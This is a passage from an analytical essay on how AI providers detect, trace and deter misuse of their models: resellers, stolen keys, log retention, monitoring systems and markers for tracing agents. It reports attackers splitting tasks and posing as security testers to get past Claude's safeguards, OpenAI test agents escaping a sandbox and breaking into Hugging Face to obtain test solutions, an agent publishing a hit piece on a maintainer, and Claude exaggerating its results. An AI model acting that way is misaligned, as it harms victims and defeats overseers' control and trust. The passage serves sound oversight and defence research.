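Gateways are especially valuable targets because one gateway may hold the keys for a whole company. Microsoft (2026) reported three compromises of AI systems in which the affected software had access to assets such as providers' keys, database logins or computing power. A gateway that issues its own keys to a company's staff and programs works rather like an authorized relay. An intruder who controls it can send requests that appear to come from any of those staff or programs.

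On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September and linked it to this market. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the attacks' low cost to hacking frameworks, scaffolds originally made for authorized testers, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using Artex, the most prominent of these frameworks, according to an FBI warning.

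The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. Downloading an open model requires no account, so no provider could have checked the attacker's identity. When an attacker uses a reseller, the provider may have checked only someone else's identity. The agency also thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

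### What low prices prove

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, observed in July 2026 that relays resell access at significant discounts on the providers' regular prices. He attributes the discounts to access the resellers did not properly pay for, such as free trials and accounts opened with stolen credit cards (Willison, 2026). Buyers want cheap usage, a way around regional bans, or data for distillation.

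People in a banned country seem to pay less than the official price for access. If identity checks made accounts hard to get, we would expect these buyers to pay more. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary access has stayed cheap despite whatever checks providers now run.

It is weaker evidence about how hard the checks are to pass, because many ordinary accounts never face one. Anthropic can also require identification when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, so a relay may lose some accounts then and carry on with the rest.

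A relay also spreads the cost of an account over many requests. Suppose it pays $100 for an account in someone else's name. If it gets $10,000 worth of usage from the account before the provider closes it, the purchase adds 1 percent to the cost of that usage, compared with 50 percent if the provider closes it after $200. A relay's low price may therefore mean that providers are slow to close accounts, even if accounts are expensive to open.

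People who buy cheap access to Claude may not get Claude. Anthropic describes a group that advertised such access but sent its customers' requests to a different model, so the group's price is not evidence of what access to Claude costs. The group also used its software to steal customers' own Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

Other relays make money from their users' conversations. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges with American models for training. A relay that earns money this way can sell access below cost.

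The prices are even weaker evidence about trusted-access programs. A relay customer normally gets a generally available model with its usual safeguards, which work the same way for every user. Z.AI tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, a generally available model with strong cyber safeguards, but gave up and switched to models it considered less protected. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offered to the public.

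The group that attacked thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed. Anthropic also warns that some groups seek restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. It can only report the attempts it noticed, so the lack of known successes doesn't prove that there were none.

Still, an account with Red Team Access would make a poor relay. Anthropic limits it to 75 approved users, all from the team named in the application, so traffic from thousands of strangers would probably stand out. The account would be much more useful to a spy making a few requests quietly than to a reseller.

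### Detection, shared intelligence and the law

Providers can shut down a relay without knowing what its users are doing, because unauthorized resale already breaks the rules. They only have to notice that the account is a relay. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which Anthropic published in February 2026 when it first disclosed distillation campaigns, noted that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and single accounts with as much traffic as a large company.

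Closing accounts one at a time may achieve little. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to work out which organization controls a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. An identity check also helps, since it can force whoever is using a suspicious account to identify themselves or lose the account.

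The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make copying less profitable. This could hurt an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects, and the customer might not find out because the changes are subtle.

Stolen keys are harder to detect because the rightful owner is using the same account, and a thief's requests may be a small part of a busy company's traffic. The provider also cannot simply ban the company. A better defence is to make stolen keys less useful. Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. For Red Team Access through its developer console, it requires customers to turn long-lived keys off. By default, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list.

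These measures would have made some of the known attacks considerably harder. The ShinyHunters affiliates could not have used a key for three weeks if it had expired after one, unless they had also stolen its replacement. But the measures apply to the trusted-access programs, while the keys in Anthropic's cases gave access to its ordinary models. An address list also does not stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the customer's network.

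Sharing intelligence helps because relays and their users spread their activity across several providers, each of which sees only part of it. NSA, CISA and FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and legitimate resellers to compare what they see. Team Cymru has already given affected providers the addresses of the relays it found, and Anthropic has told other AI companies about a network of fake dating apps that used their models alongside Claude. The apps reached Claude through Chinese resellers, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for them in two weeks. But a list of addresses goes out of date quickly when relays can move between hundreds of networks.

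A contract does little to restrain a reseller who signed up under a false name. Feldman argues that the US government has the legal means to pursue the resellers, though those who advertise on public websites evidently don't expect serious consequences at the moment. American law may be easier to enforce against the businesses they rely on, such as the US companies that hosted the cluster Team Cymru studied.

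Legal action against a relay could also recover some information the provider never had. Markovic reports that the software most relays use includes user accounts, billing for each user and a feature for auditing prompts. A relay has to know which customer to charge for each request, even if it knows that customer only by a payment account. Investigators who obtained those records might be able to trace a request to the person who sent it, which Anthropic or OpenAI could not do from the name on the relay's account.

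## What a provider can see of a customer's agent

Even when the right person is using an account, a penalty can deter misuse only if someone discovers it. The provider seems well placed to notice it, because the agent has to call the provider's model before each new step. An ordinary office task shows how much the provider can learn from those calls.

### One ticket, step by step

Suppose an online shop has built an agent to handle complaints. A shopper writes that the shop charged her twice for a pair of boots. The agent reads her ticket, looks up her payments in the shop's database, runs a command to issue a refund, and sends her an email. The provider's model chooses each action, and the shop's program carries it out.

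The provider can learn something about the agent's work from the standing instructions and tool descriptions that the program sends first. For example, a tool for issuing refunds of up to $200 suggests a shop, while a tool for running exploits suggests security testing or an attack. The provider receives the rest as the work proceeds.

| Step | What reaches the provider | What does not |
|---|---|---|
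| Read the ticket | The model's request for the ticket, then the ticket's text as the program passes it on | Whether the shopper exists, and anything the program removed or reworded |
| Query the database | The query, which the model wrote, and the rows the program returns | The rest of the database, and whether the shop may lawfully use it |
| Run the refund command | The exact command, then a message such as "refund issued" | Whether any money moved, and whether a manager, another program or nobody approved it |
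| Send the email | The address and the draft, then perhaps the word "sent" | Whether the email went out, and whether another company's model rewrote it first |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider logs this text along with the time, session and account of every call.

The provider knows that the model requested a refund, because the model wrote the request on the provider's computers. Its only evidence of what happened next is what the program reports. If the agent's job ends with the email, the program may never report back, and the last entry in the log is then a request to send an email that may or may not have gone out.

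Approval can be just as hard to see. If a manager types "go ahead" into the conversation, the provider receives the words but can't tell whether a manager, an intern or a program wrote them. If the manager instead clicks a button in the shop's own software, the provider may receive nothing. Sometimes the timing shows that nobody is reading the commands before they run, as when each result comes back within a second all night long. A five-minute gap is harder to interpret, because somebody may have reviewed the command or it may have been slow to run.

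A customer with something to hide could return false results, but the agent would then work badly. If the shop's program reports that a successful refund failed, the model will probably try again, and the shopper will get her money back twice. An attacker has the same difficulty, since an agent that isn't told whether a password worked can't plan its next move. Chocron and colleagues rely on this in a method for tracing agents from the victim's side. An operator who rewrites incoming text heavily enough to hide what is going on also removes information that the agent needs.

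But to attack a hospital's server, the model only has to know what software the server runs and how it responds, not that it belongs to a hospital. The attacker's program could replace the server's name and address with "test-server-1" before each call, and restore them before running each command. The provider would then receive a full technical record of an attack on what looked like a test machine. The attacker would also have to remove the hospital's name from every page and file the agent read, and could easily miss one. Still, a provider is likely to learn more about the kind of work an agent is doing than about who owns the target or whether the owner agreed to the work.

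Providers see more when they run the tools themselves. OpenAI offers hosted containers, temporary computing environments on its own infrastructure where a model can run commands. If the shop used one, OpenAI would know that a command had run, because OpenAI's machine would have run it. A customer can also connect the model to a remote MCP server, an outside service that offers tools in a standard format called the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI describes these servers as third-party services with their own data retention rules, so here again OpenAI can't see what they do with a request.

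### What the provider keeps

Whatever the contract says, the provider's computers have to process each prompt, and automated checks can examine it then. The contract mainly determines whether anyone can look at the prompt again later, for instance when a victim complains or when a later request makes an earlier one look suspicious.

A provider can see much of an agent's work by checking a single call. The shop's program resends the conversation with each call, so the call that produces the email also contains the ticket, the query and the refund. Unless the program has shortened the history, the provider can see the whole job from that one call. But the call doesn't include separate sessions, such as one the same customer ran the day before.

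Many companies reach these models through a cloud platform instead of the developer. One of the largest platforms is Amazon Bedrock, run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which sets out its own terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The table gives the OpenAI and AWS terms as of early November 2026, along with the rule Anthropic introduced for its strongest models. That rule applies to business customers who want to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

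| Arrangement | Text available for later checks | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in the abuse logs, but some features store data for their own purposes | OpenAI, for those features |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | None, for features that qualify | Only the customer |
| Anthropic, default for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customer data, for 30 days | Anthropic |
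| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Calls that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All calls, for up to 30 days | AWS |

Customers need OpenAI's approval for either of its reduced arrangements, and those who get it become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules. This is reasonable for a hospital that supervises its staff, but it adds no protection against a customer who intends to break the rules. Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and several features don't qualify, including its programming interfaces for agents and for stored conversations, which keep some data until the customer deletes it.

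OpenAI can also withdraw the reduced arrangements from a particular customer for particular models. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can impose "Safety Retention", under which it may keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it. It must first notify the customer in writing. This power is useful when someone has stolen an honest customer's key, but a customer who was behind the misuse would learn from the notice that OpenAI was about to start keeping records, and could stop or go elsewhere.

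On Bedrock, AWS does not share retained text with the models' developers. Anthropic has investigated many attacks that used Claude, but AWS holds the evidence of any new attack carried out through Bedrock. AWS runs its own automated detection, and its staff may review Fable traffic that a classifier flags. When AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the account holder to ask about it and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

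As an exception to its rule, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until a new monitoring system is ready. AWS gives December 31, 2026 as the end of that period on Bedrock. Members of Anthropic's cyber program get looser safeguards, and Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. As of early December 2026, however, an organization with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models may use the program with zero data retention for its internal work.

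The cloud platforms complicate this further. Members who use Google Cloud's Agent Platform must switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. The program requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Bedrock does not yet support it, so Anthropic currently admits only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption. Oddly, this means the only Bedrock customers who can get the looser cyber safeguards are those exempt from the usual record-keeping. Anthropic presumably has good reason to trust them, but it is relying on what it knew about them beforehand.

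### Monitoring text that the customer holds

According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts. OpenAI has the same concern, and also mentions people who repeatedly probe its safeguards and agents that keep acting after being told to stop.

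Many companies nevertheless can't let a provider keep their text. Anthropic's customers said that if another company held their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Some, such as law firms and drug companies, also work under rules that tightly limit who may read certain documents. Large US banks wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what data automated review could access, and when a person could look at it. Representatives of eight financial institutions spent months on these questions with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

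OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system in which software looks for patterns across many calls while the customer keeps control of the text. OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing and began introducing it in phases on September 22, 2026. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, describes how it works for customers with zero data retention:

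1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where each record is stored, but no copy.

Automated systems then look for patterns in related interactions. If they identify a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can show OpenAI the text. OpenAI already requires this system for any project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

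According to Convective, the system stores only interactions that a classifier flags or the sampling rule selects. This could matter when an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. If an attack takes 200 requests, the classifier flags none of them, and the rule selects 1 request in 100, the system would store about two of them, probably too few to reveal a pattern. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Convective's article gives the actual sampling rate.

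The customer could also try to delete the records early. OpenAI requires customers to set up their storage to prevent this, and because OpenAI keeps an index, it could presumably notice if records went missing.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system lets customers keep activity data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen keys. It sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Customers can choose separately whether to hold the data, hold the keys, and have fully automated review.

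This design suits cases where a thief or rogue employee misuses a bank's account. The bank is then a victim, and its staff can find out things that Anthropic can't, such as whether a manager authorized a test. The design is much less useful when the people running the company are behind the misuse, because they receive the warning. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it also receives a signal, or what happens if a customer ignores a flag. OpenAI at least learns that something has happened and how serious it seems.

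The weakness may not matter much for the first customers. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 organizations, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and these organizations have a lot to lose. The weakness would matter more if Anthropic offered the same terms to small firms it knew little about.

Companies can submit a form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page to have their eligibility confirmed. The system was still not generally available in early December 2026. Anthropic's announcement describes it only in outline, without the length of the rolling window or the threshold for a flag. OpenAI goes further by referring customers to a technical white paper and a setup guide. But neither company's announcement includes how many attacks its system catches or how often it flags innocent work, so it's hard to judge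 how much visibility either would restore.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, names several unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem because attackers change their methods, so the provider has to keep changing the software that looks for them, and customers must trust each new version with their private text.

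### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best evidence that a provider can recognize an agent's misconduct is a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic discovered in mid-September that a group was using Claude Code, its agentic programming tool, to break into other organizations' systems. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

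The attackers worked much as sceptics of provider monitoring would expect. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for flaws or testing passwords, that each looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole attack, while Claude carried out the tasks without the wider malicious context. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and Claude cooperated.

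Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the group anyway, because the attack was sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no person could have directed one by one. The group also sent Claude far more data than it got back as text. Anthropic took this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for someone to read. These clues came from the pattern of traffic, so Anthropic could use them even though the individual tasks looked harmless.

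Anthropic could also reconstruct how the attackers divided the work. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a victim's database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what the group would take. Anthropic could evidently see these approvals, presumably because the attackers gave them to Claude in the conversation. A provider would not see the shop manager's approval if the manager gave it by clicking a button in separate software.

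Anthropic's investigation confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, with victims including major technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, the attackers had Claude search databases, extract data and sort it by its value to an intelligence service. Evidence suggested that they had passed continuing access to other teams. Closing the attackers' Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

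After noticing the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days investigating to understand it. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers worked unnoticed. It admits only that their false story about defensive testing hid them long enough to launch the campaign.

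The case also shows why a provider can't trust everything in its records. Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, and an investigator reading the same conversations would have to check them too. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. Work spread over several accounts or vendors is even harder to recognize, because each record covers only part of it.

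### A Russian operation in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case with a more detailed record and, apparently, larger thefts. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-20006 and considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The attacker used Claude at every stage, from researching targets and building fake login pages to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also monitored whether security products detected the attacker's malware and, when one did, rewrote the malware until that product no longer detected it.

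Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organizations in the group's planning and operations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They also found one operator's online name and a setting that kept WhatsApp users from noticing that someone else was reading their messages. A provider that could see only meaningless fragments of an agent's work would not have learned any of this.

Much of the damage had still been done. The group had taken mail records from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office, and a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It had also taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The account contains plenty of evidence for investigators, but a customer deciding whether to risk misuse would also notice how much the group managed to take first.

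Anthropic uses more than its own logs to find such cases. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its detection tools and enforcement team. Outsiders can see parts of an operation that the provider can't. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described how attackers were redirecting hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware, a method that Anthropic says GTG-20006 used.

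Neither case shows how often providers fail to notice misuse. Anthropic chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, and it could only choose from operations it had found.

Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial service. But he considered them ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capability. The two groups Anthropic caught were more capable than that, which suggests that skilled attackers can't count on staying hidden. Still, both had stolen what they wanted from several victims before they lost their accounts.

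## Tracing a harmful agent to an account

Anthropic found the two espionage groups through their requests to Claude, so it already knew which accounts to close. A victim, by contrast, starts with a strange login or a missing file, and somebody then has to work out which account at which provider produced the model calls behind it. The third premise requires that someone trace the harm to an account as well as discover it.

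### Evidence in two places

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's booking system, and the hospital's logs show the address the connection came from, the login the agent used and the commands it ran. The address may belong to a hacked computer, and the login to a nurse whose password the agent stole. The logs also don't show whether Claude, GPT or some other model chose the commands.

The provider has the other half of the evidence, the text of the agent's model calls filed under an account, but its records also contain every other customer's work from that night. If the hospital reports that an agent attacked it at 2 a.m., the provider may have 100,000 sessions from around that time, some of them from legitimate security testers. Chocron and colleagues argue that neither side can link the attack to an account from its own observations. The two have to work together, and they need something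 specific to search for.

Human hackers create the same difficulty, but investigators catch some of them by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods also work for individual incidents involving agents. They worry about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organizations and one operator can run many agents at once.

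### How two investigations met

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions.

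Hugging Face had a good record of what the agents did. Its AI tools flagged the intrusion, and it used more AI to reconstruct the attack from over 17,000 logged events. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. But it did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether that model ran on a provider's servers or the attacker's own.

The agents' network connections were of limited help in tracing them, because the agents worked from many short-lived computing environments and passed messages through public services. The machines they had taken over fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site.

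The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. For the test, it had reduced the models' safeguards and confined the models to a closed environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them. An internal research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

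OpenAI's later technical report shows how slowly the two halves of the evidence were connected. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI traced the activity to the test, but at that point nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face.

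The next day, OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company. They told Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

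The credentials were useful because each was a practically unique string that both companies had found independently. The server name also helped, but only because the provider was running the agents itself. If a customer had been running them, a similar clue might have led to the customer's server, or to one the customer had rented under another name.

OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, and it could inspect its models' calls and the machines they ran on. It still took nine days from the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server to trace the activity there to its own agents. The agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert, and an agent on a customer's computers would have had no need to touch that infrastructure. OpenAI had also missed chances to act sooner. In late June, a tool detected agents from the same kind of test scanning the research network,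 but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

OpenAI also told the victim, Hugging Face, what it had discovered. A criminal who found the company's credentials among an agent's files would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### An operator without a name

Five months earlier, an agent had attacked a person instead of a company. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a small improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the submission because it was clearly AI-generated and matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

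In this case, everyone could see the harmful act and the name of the agent behind it, but the operator was unknown. In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used the agent's public activity to show that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that a program was running on its own, but it did not identify the operator. Shambaugh called the agent untraceable and asked everyone running an agent on OpenClaw, the software it used, to check whether this one was theirs.

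According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh could not check any of this, and estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

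A provider's logs might have shown whether the operator ordered the post, since such an order would probably have passed through a model call. But the operator had switched between models from several providers so that none of them could see all of the agent's activity. Using several providers need not prevent tracing. The agent must have read Shambaugh's reply before answering it, so the provider whose model processed that reply would have had his exact words in its logs, linked to an account.

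Shambaugh would have had to ask every provider to look for them, and he had no established way to do so. He had a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The agent's GitHub account went inactive after he asked the operator to shut it down. The operator therefore lost the agent but did not have to answer for it under a real name, a much smaller penalty than the argument from identity depends on.

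### Markers in what the agent reads

In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials happened to appear in both investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a match on purpose. An authorized investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in something the agent is about to read. The investigator then asks providers to search their logs from around that time for the marker.

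An agent might pretend to be in love with a pensioner and ask for money. If the pensioner goes to the police, they can take over the conversation and mention a made-up parcel number in the next reply. The agent's program passes the reply to the model, so the number ends up in the provider's log. The police send each provider the number and the time, and the provider whose log contains it can identify the account. That provider can warn or suspend the customer, or give the police the customer's details under the proper legal process. The police do not see unrelated conversations, and the operator does not have to cooperate or know about the search.

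An agent that doesn't accept messages is harder to mark. The investigator has to guess where it will go next, for instance by noticing that it is working through a company's servers in order, and leave a marked file there that records when somebody opens it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the investigator learns nothing, but the mistake doesn't cast suspicion on anybody else.

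Exact markers such as the parcel number worked almost perfectly in the researchers' tests when the operator did not alter incoming text. The search recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a test server's responses. On web pages, the result depended on where the marker was, because many agents strip or condense a page before the model reads it. Even when a second language model condensed the page, the eight most durable visible markers each survived more than 60 percent of the time.

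But a voice agent may mishear a code, and an agent that summarizes old messages to save space may drop it. So the researchers also built markers out of meaning and style. For a conversation, they listed 30 properties, each a pattern in how people write. To make sure each property was fairly common, they checked how often it appeared in 500 ordinary samples and discarded the very rare and very frequent ones.

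The investigator secretly picks *k* of these properties at random and works them into the text. The provider runs a classifier over every session in the time window and counts how many of the chosen properties it finds in each. A session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of them. A single property would fit many sessions, but a combination can be distinctive because there are more than 14 million ways to choose 9 properties from a list of 30. Setting *m* below *k* allows for properties that the agent's software loses or the classifier misses.

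The researchers tried this in three settings:

- For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic exchanges of twelve messages each, about everyday requests for help. A language model rewrote one of the user's messages for each marker. Around 180,000 unmarked exchanges served to measure false matches.
- For web browsing, they marked 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
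- For hacking, they built an agent on a small open-weight model and set it fifteen practice websites to break into. They measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions.

The table shows two matching rules for each setting, without any attempt by the operator to interfere.

| Setting | Rule | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
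| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Hacking | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

For conversations and web pages, the stricter rule cuts false matches by a large factor but misses more than a fifth of the marked sessions. The hacking results look better, since requiring all seven properties lost no marked sessions. But they are less certain, because with only 150 unmarked sessions, one false match changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked sessions in the web and hacking tests were also longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to find the properties. The researchers did not test how much of the classifier's success this explains.

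Operators who alter incoming content before the model reads it can reduce the number of matches, at a cost to the agent's performance.

The experiment did not use any provider's real logs. Real customers' conversations are surely more varied than exchanges written by one small model, and the false match rate could be higher or lower for them.

### Two hundred innocent candidates

At a false match rate of 0.20 percent, the strict rule for conversations will list about 200 innocent sessions if 100,000 sessions fall within the time window. The right session has a 79 percent chance of also being on the list; if it isn't, every session listed is innocent. A session picked at random from the list would be the right one only about once in 250 tries. The looser rule would list the right session 96.4 percent of the time, but along with about 1,500 innocent ones.

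A provider should not suspend 200 customers on this evidence, but it can rank the candidates by how many of the properties they contain and have its staff read them. Most will probably have nothing to do with a romance scam. Chocron and colleagues want this kind of review before anyone acts on a match. However, it means that staff may read the private conversations of many people who did nothing wrong.

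A narrower time window also reduces the number of innocent candidates. If the investigator knows the time precisely enough to narrow the search to 1,000 sessions, the strict rule leaves about two.

The police could also repeat the test with a newly drawn set of properties each time they reply to the scammer. If the errors in each round were independent, three rounds of the looser rule would leave an average of 0.3 innocent candidates out of 100,000 (100,000 × 0.015³), and the right session would pass all three about 90 percent of the time (0.964³). The experiment did not test repeated rounds, and the errors may well be related, since a customer whose users write in an unusual way could match repeatedly. Still, the police would have many chances to narrow the list during a scam that lasts for weeks, but probably fewer during a break-in, which may be over in a weekend.

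Exact markers rarely match the wrong session, because a long random code is very unlikely to turn up in anyone else's. This most precise form of tracing works best on operators who are not trying to hide, but it is still useful. A shop whose faulty agent is flooding another company's website with requests would presumably want to know, and may fix the fault as soon as its provider passes on the complaint.

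Even a victim who planted no marker can sometimes give providers text to search for. Any long, unique passage the agent has read can serve as an exact marker, so a hospital could supply the names of files the intruder opened. But the provider must still have the text, and it may not if the hospital discovers the break-in after two months or the customer has zero data retention. Every provider the agent might have used also has to agree to search.

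Even a perfect match identifies only an account. If the account belongs to a relay or to a company whose key somebody stole, the investigator can question the account holder but still has to find out who ran the agent.

### Identification that the agent carries

Others would rather have agents identify themselves from the start. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an AI's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity and compare it to the know-your-customer rules in finance. Chan and colleagues had the same link in mind when they compared agent identifiers to licence plates.

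Several companies sell credentials or checks for agents, sometimes under the name *know your agent*. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes one such product from Vouched, which extends the checks made on bank customers to software. An operator enrols an agent for this kind of credential, and the agent presents it to the websites it deals with. HUMAN Security helps websites tell authorized agents from malicious bots.

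Arbel and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal: the "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. Its agents would have to use a secure digital certificate for every official act, such as signing a contract or applying for a loan. The law would treat any act without the certificate as if it had never happened. Agents would then have a practical reason to use a certificate when acquiring money or renting computing power, and each certified act could be traced to the owners.

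These schemes ask much more of the operator than a log search does.

| Method | What the operator must do | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and log search | Nothing, as long as the agent uses a provider's model | An investigator must get a marker to the agent, and the provider must keep logs and search them |
| Know-your-agent credential | Enrol the agent and let it present the credential | Websites must check credentials and turn away agents that have none |
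| A-corp certificate | Set up a company with identifiable human owners and give its agents access to the certificate | The law must refuse to recognize acts without a certificate |

Arbel and colleagues discuss legal mandates because they do not expect enough operators to volunteer. Many organizations have not taken the first step of treating each agent as having its own identity. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 percent do so, while 45.6 percent run their agents on shared keys. If forty agents share a key, a provider can trace a harmful request to the company, but the company may struggle to tell which agent sent it.

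Agents also pass work to other agents. An agent arranging travel might ask a second agent to compare hotels, and the second might ask a third to make the booking. OAuth, a common standard for letting a program act on a person's behalf, handles the first of these steps well, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it cannot track authority through a longer chain. If the third agent books a hotel with money it had no right to spend, its credential may not show who gave the original instruction. They also found that existing products use incompatible formats, so one website may not recognize a credential that another accepts.

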